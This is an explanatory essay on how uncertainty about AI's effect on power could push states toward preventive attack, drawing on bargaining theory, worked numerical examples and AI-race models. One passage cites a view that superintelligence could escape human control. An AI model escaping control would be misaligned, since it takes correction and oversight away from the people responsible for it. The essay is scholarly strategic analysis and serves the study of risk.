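# How uncertainty about AI's effect on military and economic power could destabilise relations between states

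## What does strategic instability mean, and where does AI come in?

Strategic stability is a condition in which no state sees an advantage in striking first, either during a crisis or over the longer run. The idea comes from the study of nuclear weapons. Analysts now apply it to advanced artificial intelligence because governments do not know how much military and economic power the technology will bring, how soon, or to which countries, and a government that expects to be weaker later has a reason to act early.

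Suppose state A learns that state B is building much larger data centres, that B's leading researchers have stopped publishing, and that B's engineers hand a growing share of their work to AI systems. A would see these signs whether B were two years from dominating it or spending heavily on software that sells well but changes little in a war. A must decide whether to act now or wait. If B is pulling ahead, waiting could force A to accept whatever terms B later offers, but if it isn't, acting would start a needless conflict with a powerful rival.

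### Stability, power and windows

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, generally uses "instability" to mean conflict between states, not economic or institutional upheaval. One contributor, the RAND analyst Karl Mueller, considers the AI race destabilising if it leads to hostilities between countries that would not otherwise occur. For that to happen, he argues, the competition must give leaders a motive for using force, such as insecurity or a belief in their own invincibility. Deterrence must also fail, meaning that leaders with the motive decide that force is worth its risks. A state can fear a rival for years without deciding to attack it.

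The balance of power is a comparison of what states could do to one another by force. Before nuclear weapons, as the political scientist James Fearon recalls in the same collection, it depended on numbers of soldiers, tanks and aircraft, which in turn depended on population and economic size. A power shift is a change in how well two states would do against each other in a war, or in bargaining backed by force. People have long worried about such shifts. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that writers since Thucydides have regarded uneven growth as a cause of war.

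A window is a period when a state's relative strength is temporarily high (a window of opportunity) or about to fall (a window of vulnerability). State A may be in both at once, because it can still damage B's programme today but expects to lose that ability.

B, meanwhile, may be building its data centres only because it fears A. The political scientist Robert Jervis described this problem in 1978 as the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to make itself safer tend to make others feel less safe. Sarah Kreps explains that when states cannot tell defensive measures from offensive ones, they assume the worst and build up in response to each other, and each begins to fear that waiting means facing a stronger adversary. She thinks AI makes this worse than missiles did, because outsiders can count missiles, while much of the progress in AI is in private companies' code, data and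 computing clusters.

### Preventive and preemptive attack

RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study for the US Air Force, sets out the standard distinction between preemptive and preventive attacks. A state launches a preemptive attack because it believes that the enemy is about to attack and that it is better to strike first than second. Such attacks are rare; the classic example is Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967, which began the Six-Day War. In a preventive attack, the threat is more distant, but the attacker wants to fight sooner rather than later, usually because it expects the military balance to move in the enemy's favour. RAND's examples are Israel's raid on the Osirak nuclear facility in Iraq in 1981 and the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003.

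The difference matters legally because international law accepts a truly preemptive attack as self-defence but usually does not accept a preventive one. It also changes what the attacker needs to know. If A expects B's bombers tomorrow, it has to be right about that one attack, whereas acting out of fear of B's AI programme requires it to be right about an unfinished technology, B's plans, and its own strength several years from now.

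The two kinds of attack still follow similar enough logic that RAND places them on one continuum, which it calls anticipatory attack. A government finds either kind more attractive the surer it is that the enemy will strike and the more it expects to gain by striking first. But political costs can outweigh a considerable military advantage, which is why Israel decided against a preemptive attack on Egypt in October 1973.

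Writers on AI often say "preemptive" where they mean "preventive". Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, describes a "preemptive war" in which one state uses force to stop another from achieving or deploying AI that the first state regards as an intolerable future threat. In RAND's terms, that war is preventive. The US National Security Strategy of 2002 had already used "preemptive" for attacks on threats that were not yet imminent. The two categories can also overlap. If A came to believe that B would switch on a system next week that could disable A's nuclear forces, a threat that A had feared for years would become imminent.

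Mueller deliberately uses "preventive attack" to cover cyberattacks and sabotage as well as armed force. This broader meaning suits AI, which a rival could damage without deploying an army.

### Four things a government does not know

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, though definitions vary. Mueller requires that the system be able to improve itself, while Fearon stretches the term to cover any task that only people could do until recently or that people cannot do at all. Superintelligence is AI that is far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Fearon considers "vastly exceeds human capabilities" more a placeholder than a definition, because nobody can describe abilities that are assumed to be inconceivable. He prefers to ask what such a system still could not do. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat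 can be hard to conceive of without being improbable.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for a state to impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sets out how AI could produce such a lead, though every step of the argument is open to dispute. At some point, AI systems do most AI research. Human expertise then no longer limits the pace, each generation of systems helps to build the next, and a small lead widens. The leader uses the same systems to develop drone swarms, defences against nuclear missiles, cyberattacks that disable a rival's means of retaliation, and factories that multiply their own output. Eventually it can disarm its rivals with little loss to itself.

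Experts disagree about whether AI can produce a large power shift at all, and Amadori and colleagues sort their opinions into three camps. Believers in "dominance" accept the chain above. Believers in "replacement" expect AI to take over much human work, perhaps nearly all of it, without yielding any military technology that lets one country prevail over the rest. Believers in "extinction" expect superintelligence to escape human control, in which case no state gains anything. Even a large shift could take different forms. *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, distinguishes a sudden "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack so effective that the victim cannot hit back, from a systemic change in how armed forces hide, find targets and organise command. A rival would probably have some time to respond to a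 systemic change, but almost none to respond to a wonder weapon.

The date is just as uncertain, and three contributors to the collection by Kreps and colleagues disagree about it. Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Mueller does not expect AGI before the 2030s, and Kreps puts it 15 to 30 years away. A 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, which Rendall and colleagues cite, gave an even chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047, and estimates have shortened quickly since then. A also has to guess how long B would need to turn AGI into usable strength. Mueller assumes armies and economies would need more than a few years to absorb it, while Brundage thinks the strategic situation could change within weeks or months.

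Building the best system also does not determine who gains from it. In Mitre's view, the history of military innovation suggests that adopting a technology matters more than reaching the breakthrough first. For Mueller, this could mean that China's leaders would be content to let American firms reach AGI first, expecting to steal the results and put them to better use, which would give them little reason to attack American laboratories. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI that a private company had built. No country or company will keep a lead for long if espionage works well enough.

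What the gainer would do with its strength is the hardest of these things to find out, because it depends on the intentions of a future government. Amadori and colleagues describe some believers in dominance who imagine the leader forcibly shutting down every other AI programme, and others who imagine it offering non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits to rivals that give up the race. A cannot tell in advance which it would get. B can promise moderation now, but it has no obvious way to bind itself to that promise once it is much stronger. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and it is central to the bargaining theory of war.

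In the worst case for A, four things happen: AI shifts power greatly, it does so soon, the shift favours B, and B exploits it. Suppose, for illustration, that A gives each of these an even chance, assuming the earlier ones happen. The worst case then has a probability of one in sixteen, or about 6 per cent. A government might accept that risk of losing a market, but perhaps not of losing its independence.

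### Real and perceived power shifts

State A acts on what its leaders believe A and B could do to each other, and those beliefs can be wrong. If B is gaining power and A sees it, A has a limited time to act before B becomes stronger. If A misses the shift, it does nothing and later finds itself outmatched. If A sees a shift that is not happening, it may attack a programme that would never have threatened it, and B, knowing the programme was harmless, will see the attack as aggression. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003 partly because they believed it had weapons stockpiles, which they never found.

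This is why Mueller holds that decision-makers' expectations about progress towards AGI matter more for stability than the actual rate of progress, and why Mitre told senators that nations' perceptions of AGI could become "as critical as the technology itself". Rendall and colleagues apply the point to nuclear forces, arguing that a government that feared AI could find its submarines and mobile missiles might be quicker to fire in a crisis, even if AI could never find them. Governments can also be overconfident. Two governments may each conclude that AI favours their own side, and one of them may enter a confrontation without knowing that the other has already broken into its networks. Disbelief can keep the peace for a while, since leaders who regard superintelligence as science fiction have no reason to attack anyone over it.

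Public talk of a race feeds these beliefs. In 2017 Vladimir Putin said that the nation leading in AI would "become the ruler of the world", and China set a goal of leading the field by 2030. That view was commonplace in world capitals by 2019, when *Killer Apps*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS, criticised the arms-race story as a mistake and a source of new risks. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote in August 2026 that it was important to speed up American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals. By September President Donald Trump was declaring "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

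Rendall and colleagues, who collect these recent statements, doubt that China is in the same race. They do not yet see secrecy and technology controls like those of the nuclear arms race, China's public conduct does not obviously suggest that it is rushing to build superintelligence, and Washington has loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to Chinese buyers. They worry that China may feel compelled to race if the idea of a race becomes widely accepted.

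Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, identify the most important belief in that story as the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will enjoy an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether this expectation could tempt states into war, either to secure the advantage or to deny it to a rival.

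### The range of risky actions

A has many options between waiting and war. The mildest is a crash programme of its own. This harms nobody directly, but because of the security dilemma B will see it as a threat, and Brundage warns that developers in a hurry cut corners on safety. Export bans are a stronger measure. American controls on advanced chips slow China's progress and make it fairly clear to Beijing that Washington wants to stay ahead. Crash programmes and export bans are still peaceful competition, and Mueller's definition of preventive attack excludes them.

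Theft of AI technology is a borderline case of strategic instability. Brundage cites reports that a hacker broke into OpenAI in 2023 and that a Chinese national stole trade secrets from Google, along with RAND's finding that leading AI companies are years away from reliably keeping out sophisticated state attackers. Theft could make relations between states more or less stable. A state that can copy its rival's work has less reason to fear falling behind, but a leader that is losing its advantage to theft may come to think it has limited time to act. Mueller notes that preventive attack could also appeal to the leading state, as a way of preserving its lead.

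States could also go beyond theft and use sabotage or force. Mueller's list of possible targets includes laboratories, chip factories, data centres, power supplies, the AI models themselves, and the people who build or finance them. The means range from cyberattacks and assassination to long-range missiles. He pays particular attention to how extreme an attack is and how easily the victim can trace it. A missile strike is clearly deliberate, but a training run that keeps failing might be the work of saboteurs or careless engineers. A victim that cannot identify its attacker will struggle to threaten retaliation, which makes covert sabotage tempting. A proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would use the threat of sabotage as a deterrent.

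Open strikes on facilities are more serious, especially between states with nuclear weapons. In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States, which had causes other than AI.

The most serious action on the list is a war over Taiwan. The island produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, and its disputed status already raises fears of a conflict between China and the United States. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to increase the chance that a crisis in the Taiwan Strait would lead to war. Mueller observes that if the two countries were already fighting over the island itself, either might attack the other's AI industry to coerce or weaken its opponent.

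## Why would a state fight over power it has not yet lost?

War destroys lives, money and equipment. Two states in a dispute could avoid these losses by dividing what they want roughly as they expect a war to divide it. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, describes the central puzzle about war as why states sometimes fight anyway. In his view, an explanation must show what kept them from reaching a deal that both would have preferred, as well as showing that a government had good reasons to fight.

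Fearon's example has two players who must divide $100. Either can start a fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. A fight is therefore worth $30 to each player (half of $100, less $20), and both do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30. Fearon calls these splits the bargaining range. A declining state A and a rising state B should have such a range too. B does not want A to attack while B is still weak, so it should be willing to make concessions to A to prevent this.

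### How bargains fail

One obstacle is private information. If both players are certain that they would win, each values a fight at $80, and no division of $100 will satisfy them both. Fearon points out that two fully rational governments with the same information would arrive at the same odds, so if they disagree, at least one must know something that the other does not, perhaps about its weapons, its plans or its willingness to fight. It could tell its rival, but governments exaggerate their strength to get better terms, and rivals know this. Telling the truth can also remove an advantage. If Japan had explained to Russia in 1904 how it meant to win, it would have made victory less likely. Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, expects AI to worsen the problem, since a state cannot easily see its rival's algorithms.

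Another possible obstacle is a stake that nobody can divide, such as a throne. Fearon doubts that this matters much, since states can usually pay compensation or bring other issues into the deal. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that even if the stake is indivisible, the two states could draw lots for it with the same odds of winning as in a war, and avoid the losses of fighting. But the loser of the draw might refuse to hand over the prize, so Powell treats indivisible stakes as a commitment problem.

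A commitment problem can lead to war even when neither side is hiding anything. Powell thinks commitment problems explain some wars better than private information does. In 1939, Britain became more willing to fight as it grew surer of what Hitler wanted. If a lack of information were the only obstacle to a settlement, learning more about him should have made one easier to reach.

When state A is losing power relative to state B, the shift creates a commitment problem. To keep A from attacking today, B must offer A at least as much as A expects to gain from a war. If B cannot hand over that much at once, it has to promise the rest for later. But by then A will be weaker, and B will have no reason to give more than A could then extract by threatening war. A foresees this and attacks while it still has the strength. Powell shows that bargaining breaks down when the shift is so large and fast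 that what a state could secure by fighting changes from one period to the next by more than a deal would save.

In Fearon's account, A attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once B is stronger. This can happen even if B is not malicious and would never attack, and even if A judges B correctly.

Powell finds the same mechanism behind preemptive attack. If striking first brings a large advantage, a state that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to strike first, and that chance is itself a sudden shift in power. The mechanism also applies to disputes over sources of strength. Finland refused to give Stalin a few small islands in 1939 partly because it expected him to use them to press for more. A demand that a country surrender its most advanced chips would raise the same fear. In Powell's analysis, however, the mechanism leads to war over concessions only if a single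 concession would sharply change the odds of victory.

Delaney argues that advanced AI makes it unusually hard for states to commit to agreements. A state that breaks a treaty normally loses trade and cooperation, but nobody could punish a state that had a decisive strategic advantage. He thinks a country that develops superintelligence alone would have a more than 50 per cent chance of gaining such an advantage. One reader of his essay, who had spent some time on the question, replied that the chance was below 10 per cent.

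### A worked example

The numbers below are an illustration in the spirit of Powell's model, not an estimate for any real pair of states.

Two states, A and B, dispute a stake worth 1 each year. The discount factor d is 0.9, so a benefit next year is worth 0.9 of the same benefit today, and the stake is worth 1/(1 − d), or 10, over all years. A would win a war today with probability p = 0.5, but from next year its chance falls to p − D. Fighting reduces A's payoff by c, and the winner keeps the stake for good. B makes the offers, and A either accepts them or fights.

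For A, war now is worth p/(1 − d) − c. If c is 1, that comes to 5 − 1 = 4.

The most B can do for A this year is to give it the whole stake, worth 1. From next year, B will offer only enough to stop A from fighting at its new, worse odds, and it will offer nothing if a war would no longer be worth anything to A. Peace is therefore worth at most

1 + d × max[0, (p − D)/(1 − d) − c].

With c = 1, war becomes the better choice once D exceeds about 0.067, so a drop in A's chance of winning from 50 to 43 per cent is enough. Fearon's formula for preventive war gives the same threshold.

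Now suppose A's chance of winning is about to fall to 20 per cent. B could promise A 0.45 of the stake every year for ever. This would be worth 4.5 to A, and both states would do better than if they fought. But next year A would settle for 0.1 a year, so B would have no reason to keep giving it the other 0.35. A can therefore count on at most 1.9 from peace, which is less than it expects from war, so it fights.

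If the same fall instead takes five years, at six percentage points a year, B can keep the peace by giving A 0.94 of the stake in the first year, then 0.88, 0.82, 0.76 and 0.70 in the next four, and 0.10 a year after that. A ends up just as weak, but it would never gain by attacking. Another of Delaney's readers expects even superintelligence to look mostly like a harmless commercial product, with its military uses growing slowly. If that is right, the shift may be gradual enough for this kind of peace.

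The cost of war matters in an uneven way:

| Cost of war to A (c) | Value to A of war now | Fall in A's chance of winning beyond which war pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6.7 percentage points |
| 2 | 3 | 7.8 percentage points |
| 3 | 2 | 8.9 percentage points |
| 4 or more | 1 or less | None |

Tripling A's losses in a war, from 1 to 3, barely raises the threshold. If the losses are 4, war is worth only 1 to A, which A can also get by taking this year's stake and conceding everything afterwards. Above 4, no shift, however large or sudden, makes war worthwhile. Powell's own model, in which war destroys a share of the stake, gives a similar result. If A has an even chance of winning and both states are patient, war is never worthwhile once it would destroy more than a third of the stake, which a nuclear war could easily do.

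This is only partly reassuring because, as Fearon notes, c measures the cost of war relative to the value of the stake. If A's leaders thought that B's lead in AI would end their country's independence, they would value the stake more highly, and c would be smaller for the same war.

A might also have a way to attack with smaller losses. Suppose that sabotage would stop B's rise as surely as winning a war, and that A would lose 1 by it, plus another 100 if it set off a war. If the risk of that war is 1 per cent, A's expected loss is 2, and sabotage is worthwhile for any shift above 7.8 points. If the risk is 5 per cent, the expected loss is 6 and sabotage is never worthwhile. A government's decision could therefore depend on whether it puts the risk of escalation at 1 or 5 per cent, and it would have little evidence for either figure.

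The example also assumes that victory lasts. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, criticise the standard theory for not explaining how fighting solves the commitment problem. If B survives and recovers, A will face the same decision again. In the example, if victory secured the stake for only four years, war would be worth about 0.7 to A, and no shift in power would justify it. This is a serious problem for any plan to bomb data centres that the victim could rebuild.

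### Why the declining state hurries and the rising one waits

Formal models identify when war would be worthwhile for a state, while window theory describes how governments behave as the balance of power shifts. Van Evera's lecture notes, *Military Power and the Causes of War*, give the basic hypothesis that war becomes more likely when the balance of power between states swings more widely.

Even if a declining state does not plan to attack, it wants to settle disputes before its position gets worse. It also takes more risks in those disputes, because a war now would be less bad for it than a war later. In Van Evera's account, this haste cuts negotiations short and leaves little time for clear warnings, so an opponent may underestimate how willing the declining state is to fight. Agreements also become harder to reach, because the declining state expects its rival to break them later.

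B has an interest in waiting. In the version of the example where A's chance of winning falls to 20 per cent in a single step, B's chance rises from 50 to 80 per cent in a year, and B would give up the whole stake for that year to avoid a fight. It also has reason to avoid provocations and to keep quiet about how fast it is growing. This does little to reassure A, since a peaceful B and a B that was biding its time would behave in much the same way. Fearon suggests that B could reassure A more convincingly by limiting or giving away some of the source of its new strength. European powers once did something similar when a state that gained territory let its rivals make matching gains.

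Rising states sometimes provoke conflict themselves. Van Evera cites the political scientist Robert Gilpin, who thought that such states come to expect higher status and a wider sphere of influence, and that their demands bring them into conflict with others. Fearon adds that a rising state may seek a fight to show that it is stronger than others realise.

A declining state also needs a reasonable chance of winning before it will act on its fears. The political scientist Dale Copeland therefore sees great powers that are declining but still militarily strong as the main danger of major war. Levy, in *Preventive War*, agrees that weaker states rarely start preventive wars, though Japan did so against the United States in 1941. Drawing on Copeland, he explains why the danger is greater with two leading powers than with several. Where there are several, a declining state may find allies to help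 it deter the rising state later, and it is more exposed to a third power if it weakens itself in a preventive war. If the United States and China are far ahead of everyone else in AI, neither consideration will restrain them much.

In Levy's account, the preventive motive is stronger when the expected shift in power is large, permanent and fast, and especially when it will carry the rival across a threshold such as acquiring nuclear weapons. Speed matters partly because leaders do not know how far their rival will rise, and they treat a rapid rise as a sign that the rival will rise far. The motive is also stronger if leaders expect the rival to exploit its new position.

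Leaders' character and political systems can make preventive war more or less likely. Levy cites evidence that people take greater risks to avoid losses than to make gains, which favours risking war when every option looks bad. Elected leaders, however, must answer for a war they start now, but can leave the consequences of waiting to their successors. Levy cannot think of any war that the preventive motive alone was sufficient to cause.

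A state could also choose war because keeping the peace is too expensive. Powell treats this as a separate mechanism, in which a state may be able to deter its rival indefinitely, but only by spending so much on arms every year that one attempt to remove the threat looks cheaper. President Eisenhower worried in 1953 that the unending cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union could drive the United States either to war or to some form of dictatorship.

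### Decline without war

Declining states have choices other than war. They can retrench, giving up distant commitments to save their strength for what matters most. They can also look for allies, build up their arms or try to revive their economies. Britain did not fight the United States when the Americans overtook it at the end of the nineteenth century, and the United States did not attack the Soviet or Chinese nuclear programmes. *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992) concludes that power shifts have only sometimes led to war and that no democracy has started a preventive war. Levy considers the claim about democracies too strong, but finds it plausible that they are more reluctant than other states to start one.

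These cases are consistent with the theory, which does not predict that every decline will end in war. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. In the worked example, A's slow decline over five years looks much like retrenchment, since A accepts a smaller share each year and is never better off fighting. A more serious objection is that the theory's conditions may rarely occur. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, call economic shifts that are both large and rapid "exceedingly rare".

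Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, compared preventive war to suicide "for fear of death". In *Causes of War*, Van Evera finds that real windows, periods when a state would do better to fight now than later, are rare. But he also finds that policymakers often believe in windows that do not exist, and he holds such mistakes responsible for many modern wars.

Levy points out that a fast shift also leaves the declining state less time for alternatives to war, such as arming, finding allies or coming to terms with its rival. If Brundage is right that AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months, A could not negotiate and equip a new alliance before B pulled ahead. A would have time to try if Mueller is right that armies and economies will need more than a few years to absorb AGI.

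## Does uncertainty make an early attack more likely or less?

In the worked example, state A knew that its chance of winning a war was about to fall, and by how much. No government knows this about the effect of AI. That uncertainty gives A a reason to wait, because the shift it fears may never come, but also a reason to act on suspicion, because the shift may come without warning.

### A shift that may never come

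Return to the case in which B's rise would cut A's chance of winning from 50 to 20 per cent, and a war costs A 1. War now is still worth 4 to A. This time, though, the shift happens next year only with probability q. If it happens, A's position from next year is worth 1, and otherwise it is still worth 4. The most that peace can give A is therefore

1 + 0.9 × [q × 1 + (1 − q) × 4] = 4.6 − 2.7q.

War becomes the better choice for A once q, the chance it assigns to the shift, exceeds about 0.22. A would attack if it were sure of the shift, but would wait if it put the chance at one in five.

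Even if B's success would leave A with no hope of winning a war, the value of q above which A attacks falls only from 22 per cent to about 17 per cent. If fighting also did A no harm, the threshold would be about 11 per cent. The threshold applies to each year separately, so a programme with a 10 per cent chance of success every year need never provoke an attack, although it will probably succeed within seven years.

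In *Arms Diffusion and War*, Bas and Coe (2012) model two states that may each acquire new weapons by chance. They show that decisions about war depend on the shift in power that states expect, not the one that occurs, so even rational governments can attack to prevent a shift that would never have come or fail to attack before one that does.

Bas and Coe's model also covers a period in which neither side has the new technology, as is now the case with AGI. War is more likely in that period if one side has a better chance of getting the technology than the other. If A thinks that a shift of 30 percentage points is as likely to favour itself as B, peace is worth up to 4.6 and A waits. But war also becomes more likely if both states expect a war once one of them has the technology. A then fears a later war as well as a worse peace, which makes waiting less attractive.

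*Peaceful Uncertainty* argues that standard models predict too many wars because they assume states know how power will shift. In the paper's model, states estimate future shifts from past and present capabilities, and their uncertainty about those shifts makes peace more likely. This finding is less reassuring for AI, because a rival's past budgets and data centres give little idea of what its next system will be able to do.

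### The value of waiting

Waiting also gives A time to learn. Suppose A were sure to detect the shift before it took effect. It could accept B's concessions this year and, if the shift proved real, fight next year with its chance of winning still at 50 per cent. Peace this year would be worth up to 4.6 however likely the shift was, so A would gain nothing by attacking now.

If A might miss the shift, its decision depends on how good its intelligence is:

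| Chance that the shift is coming | How often A must detect it in time for waiting to pay |
|---|---|
| 25 per cent | 11 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 56 per cent |
| 75 per cent | 70 per cent |
| 100 per cent | 78 per cent |

A government with good intelligence can wait even when it expects a rival to overtake it, while one with poor intelligence may attack merely because a rival could overtake it. Waiting does not prevent war if the shift in power is real, but it avoids wars over shifts that would never have happened.

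The warning has to arrive while A can still act on it. A may have months to respond if it learns that B is building an unusually large data centre, but it will be too late if B has already trained a powerful system and copied it to a dozen sites.

### Programmes that a rival cannot see

The discussion so far has treated B's rise as a matter of chance. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2014) points out that most large and rapid power shifts result from a decision to invest in military strength. A can try to influence B's decision, but its success depends on how much of B's investment it can see.

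If A can see everything that B does, B cannot gain from a programme that would greatly shift power. A would attack before B finished, and B would have paid for the programme only to end up in a war. The threat of preventive war therefore deters B from starting, which leaves A with no reason to attack.

If B can hide the programme, it may hope to finish before A finds out. A knows this and cannot safely wait for proof, because the first proof may be a finished weapon that makes B too strong to attack. A may therefore strike without conclusive evidence, as the American-led coalition did in Iraq in 2003. In the two-state example, A has reason to attack if it thinks the chance that B has a programme is slightly more than 22 per cent. If A always attacked at that level of suspicion, and its estimates were accurate, more than three-quarters of its attacks would hit a state that had no programme.

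If A never attacked on suspicion that B was arming, B would always arm, but if A always attacked, B would have little reason to. Bas and Coe explain that in models of this kind, B may arm some of the time and A may attack some of the time, so neither can be sure what the other will do.

The deterrent in the visible case would be weaker for AI than for nuclear weapons. B has commercial reasons to build data centres, so A's threat would have to outweigh the profits as well as the military gains. States also usually know whether a rival has an AI programme. The United States and China each know that the other is working on advanced AI, but neither can be sure how far the other has come.

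In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, President Truman wrote a note to himself about dropping one on Stalin. He knew that the Soviet Union was working on its own bomb, but he did nothing to stop it, and the Soviets tested one three years later. Bas and Coe find some evidence that he held back partly because he expected the Soviets to take much longer to build a bomb. Other accounts emphasise moral qualms or the United States' lack of readiness for war.

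Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, study a state that gets only occasional glimpses of its rival's nuclear programme. The programme has an early stage and a final one, and the observer attacks once success seems imminent. Each year without news makes success seem closer, because the programme has had more time to advance. If the observer then sees that the programme is still in its early stage, its estimate of the chance that success is imminent falls back to zero.

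Suppose a programme has a one-in-five chance each year of reaching the final stage and, once there, a one-in-five chance of success each year, including the first. The formula in Bas and Coe's appendix then puts the observer's estimate of the chance that the programme is in its final stage at 17 per cent after one year without news, 29 per cent after two and 44 per cent after four. An observer that attacks once this estimate reaches 40 per cent would do so after the fourth year, even though the programme would more likely than not still be in its early stage.

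A long period without news of a bomb is less alarming if programmes usually move quickly from the final stage to a working weapon, because it suggests that this one has stalled. That inference is sound only because Bas and Coe assume that everyone learns at once when a state acquires the bomb. A company or government could keep a powerful AI system secret for months, so A would have little reason to be reassured if B had not shown one.

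Bas and Coe report that the progress of nuclear programmes and intelligence estimates of that progress explain most encounters between states seeking the bomb and states that might have attacked them. They also find that better monitoring can encourage a state to seek nuclear weapons. One possible reason is that a state that trusts its intelligence will wait longer before attacking, which gives its rival more room to start a programme.

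### When knowing a rival's strength is dangerous

Better information can also change how carefully states develop a technology. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states racing to build a powerful and dangerous technology, such as advanced AI. The "risk" in the title is that of an accident that harms both states, not of war. Each state decides how much of its research capability to give up for safety. Giving up more makes an accident less likely but lowers the state's chance of winning the race.

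Enmity and decisiveness also matter. Enmity is how much a state minds if its rival wins and uses the technology safely. Decisiveness is how much a small lead in performance improves the chance of winning. When decisiveness is low, luck plays a large part and neither state gains much by cutting corners.

The situation is safest when neither state knows even its own capability, because neither can tell whether neglecting safety would help, but this is also the least realistic case. It is more useful to compare a race in which each state knows only its own capability with one in which both capabilities are public. If the states learn that they are far apart, the leader can be careful and the laggard has little to gain from haste, but both neglect safety if they learn that they are close.

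Emery-Xu and colleagues give exact formulas for the extreme case in which the stronger performer always wins. If enmity is 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, a leader whose capability is at least 0.9 above its rival's takes every precaution. With a lead of 0.45 it takes half of them, and with a lead of 0.09 it takes a tenth. In each case, the laggard takes a tenth as many precautions as the leader.

Public knowledge is therefore more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high. In a high-enmity case plotted by Emery-Xu and colleagues, public knowledge becomes the more dangerous of the two once decisiveness passes 6. At that level, a lead of 0.1 in performance would win the race about 65 per cent of the time, on a scale where capabilities run from 0 to 1.44. If the first state to reach AGI would gain an overwhelming advantage, as some people expect, the race may be more decisive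 than this, at least near the end. Showing two closely matched rivals how close they are could then make both more reckless.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of private information with the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, and Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". They hoped that the United States would give up the race, but it built faster. By 1961, when Washington learned that its estimates were wrong, the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The example shows that a race can speed up when a state wrongly believes it is behind. It is weaker evidence for the model's claims about safety, because the danger in this case was the build-up of missiles, not an accident in developing them.

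In newer models of AI races, too, uncertainty can either encourage or discourage racing. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which assumes that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, certainty might encourage a confident leader to race, but doubt about whether superintelligence is possible can leave neither player sure of winning. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) considers firms that would prefer to stop if and only if their rivals stopped too. If they cannot reliably observe one another, they fall into a war of attrition, in which each keeps going in the hope that the others will give up first.

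### The dispute over speed

Kreps and Brundage disagree about which part of the AI race is the most dangerous. Kreps thinks it is the period before AGI, when states cannot judge one another's capabilities, intentions or limits. She compares it with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. This period would be shorter if AGI arrived sooner and governments could see it coming. She also expects AGI, once it exists, to steady relations by helping leaders forecast how a rival would interpret a blockade or a new military doctrine.

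Brundage thinks the danger is speed. He says companies now give outsiders days or weeks to test a new model, whereas two years earlier they sometimes held models back for many months. By his 2025 account, the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each let the company relax its safeguards if competitors do. He expects similar pressure to make armed forces rely on automated systems, which could set off a "flash war" that escalates before anyone can intervene. The Cold War became fairly stable only after long experience and much diplomacy, and states may have less time to adapt to AI.

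Whether reaching AGI sooner would lower the total risk of an attack depends on how much the hurry would raise the risk in each year. Suppose, for illustration, that each year before AGI carries a 1 per cent risk of an attack caused by misjudgement. Over 20 years, the total risk is about 18 per cent. If AGI came in 5 years at the same annual risk, the total would be about 5 per cent. Speed would therefore reduce the danger unless it raised the annual risk to about 4 per cent or more. Kreps gives reasons to fear the waiting period, and Brundage gives reasons to think that a hurried year is more dangerous than a slow one, but neither has evidence of how much more dangerous it is.

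A fast shift in power can be dangerous even when both states have perfect information. In the worked example, A and B knew everything about each other, and A still attacked because its chance of winning was about to drop all at once. Kreps partly avoids this problem by treating AGI as a tool for prediction and planning, not mainly as a weapon. But a government that believed its rival's AGI would be a weapon would still have less time to find a peaceful response.

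Her case also assumes moderate transparency, in which governments and rival companies could see test results, the scale of training and other signs of capability, even if the designs stayed secret. Brundage expects that outsiders will be able to estimate a rival's computing power but will struggle to tell how the rival is using it. Delaney adds that learning how advanced its rival was could make a country more worried and more willing to fight.

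Racing tends to destroy the openness that Kreps's argument depends on. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that American, Soviet and German physicists openly published major findings on nuclear fission until a bomb began to look feasible. American scientists then started to conceal their results. Kreps recognises that a state may put itself at a disadvantage if it opens its programme while its rival stays secretive, and that China might see an advantage in secrecy. She suggests moving in small, verifiable steps, but a fast race would leave little time to arrange them.

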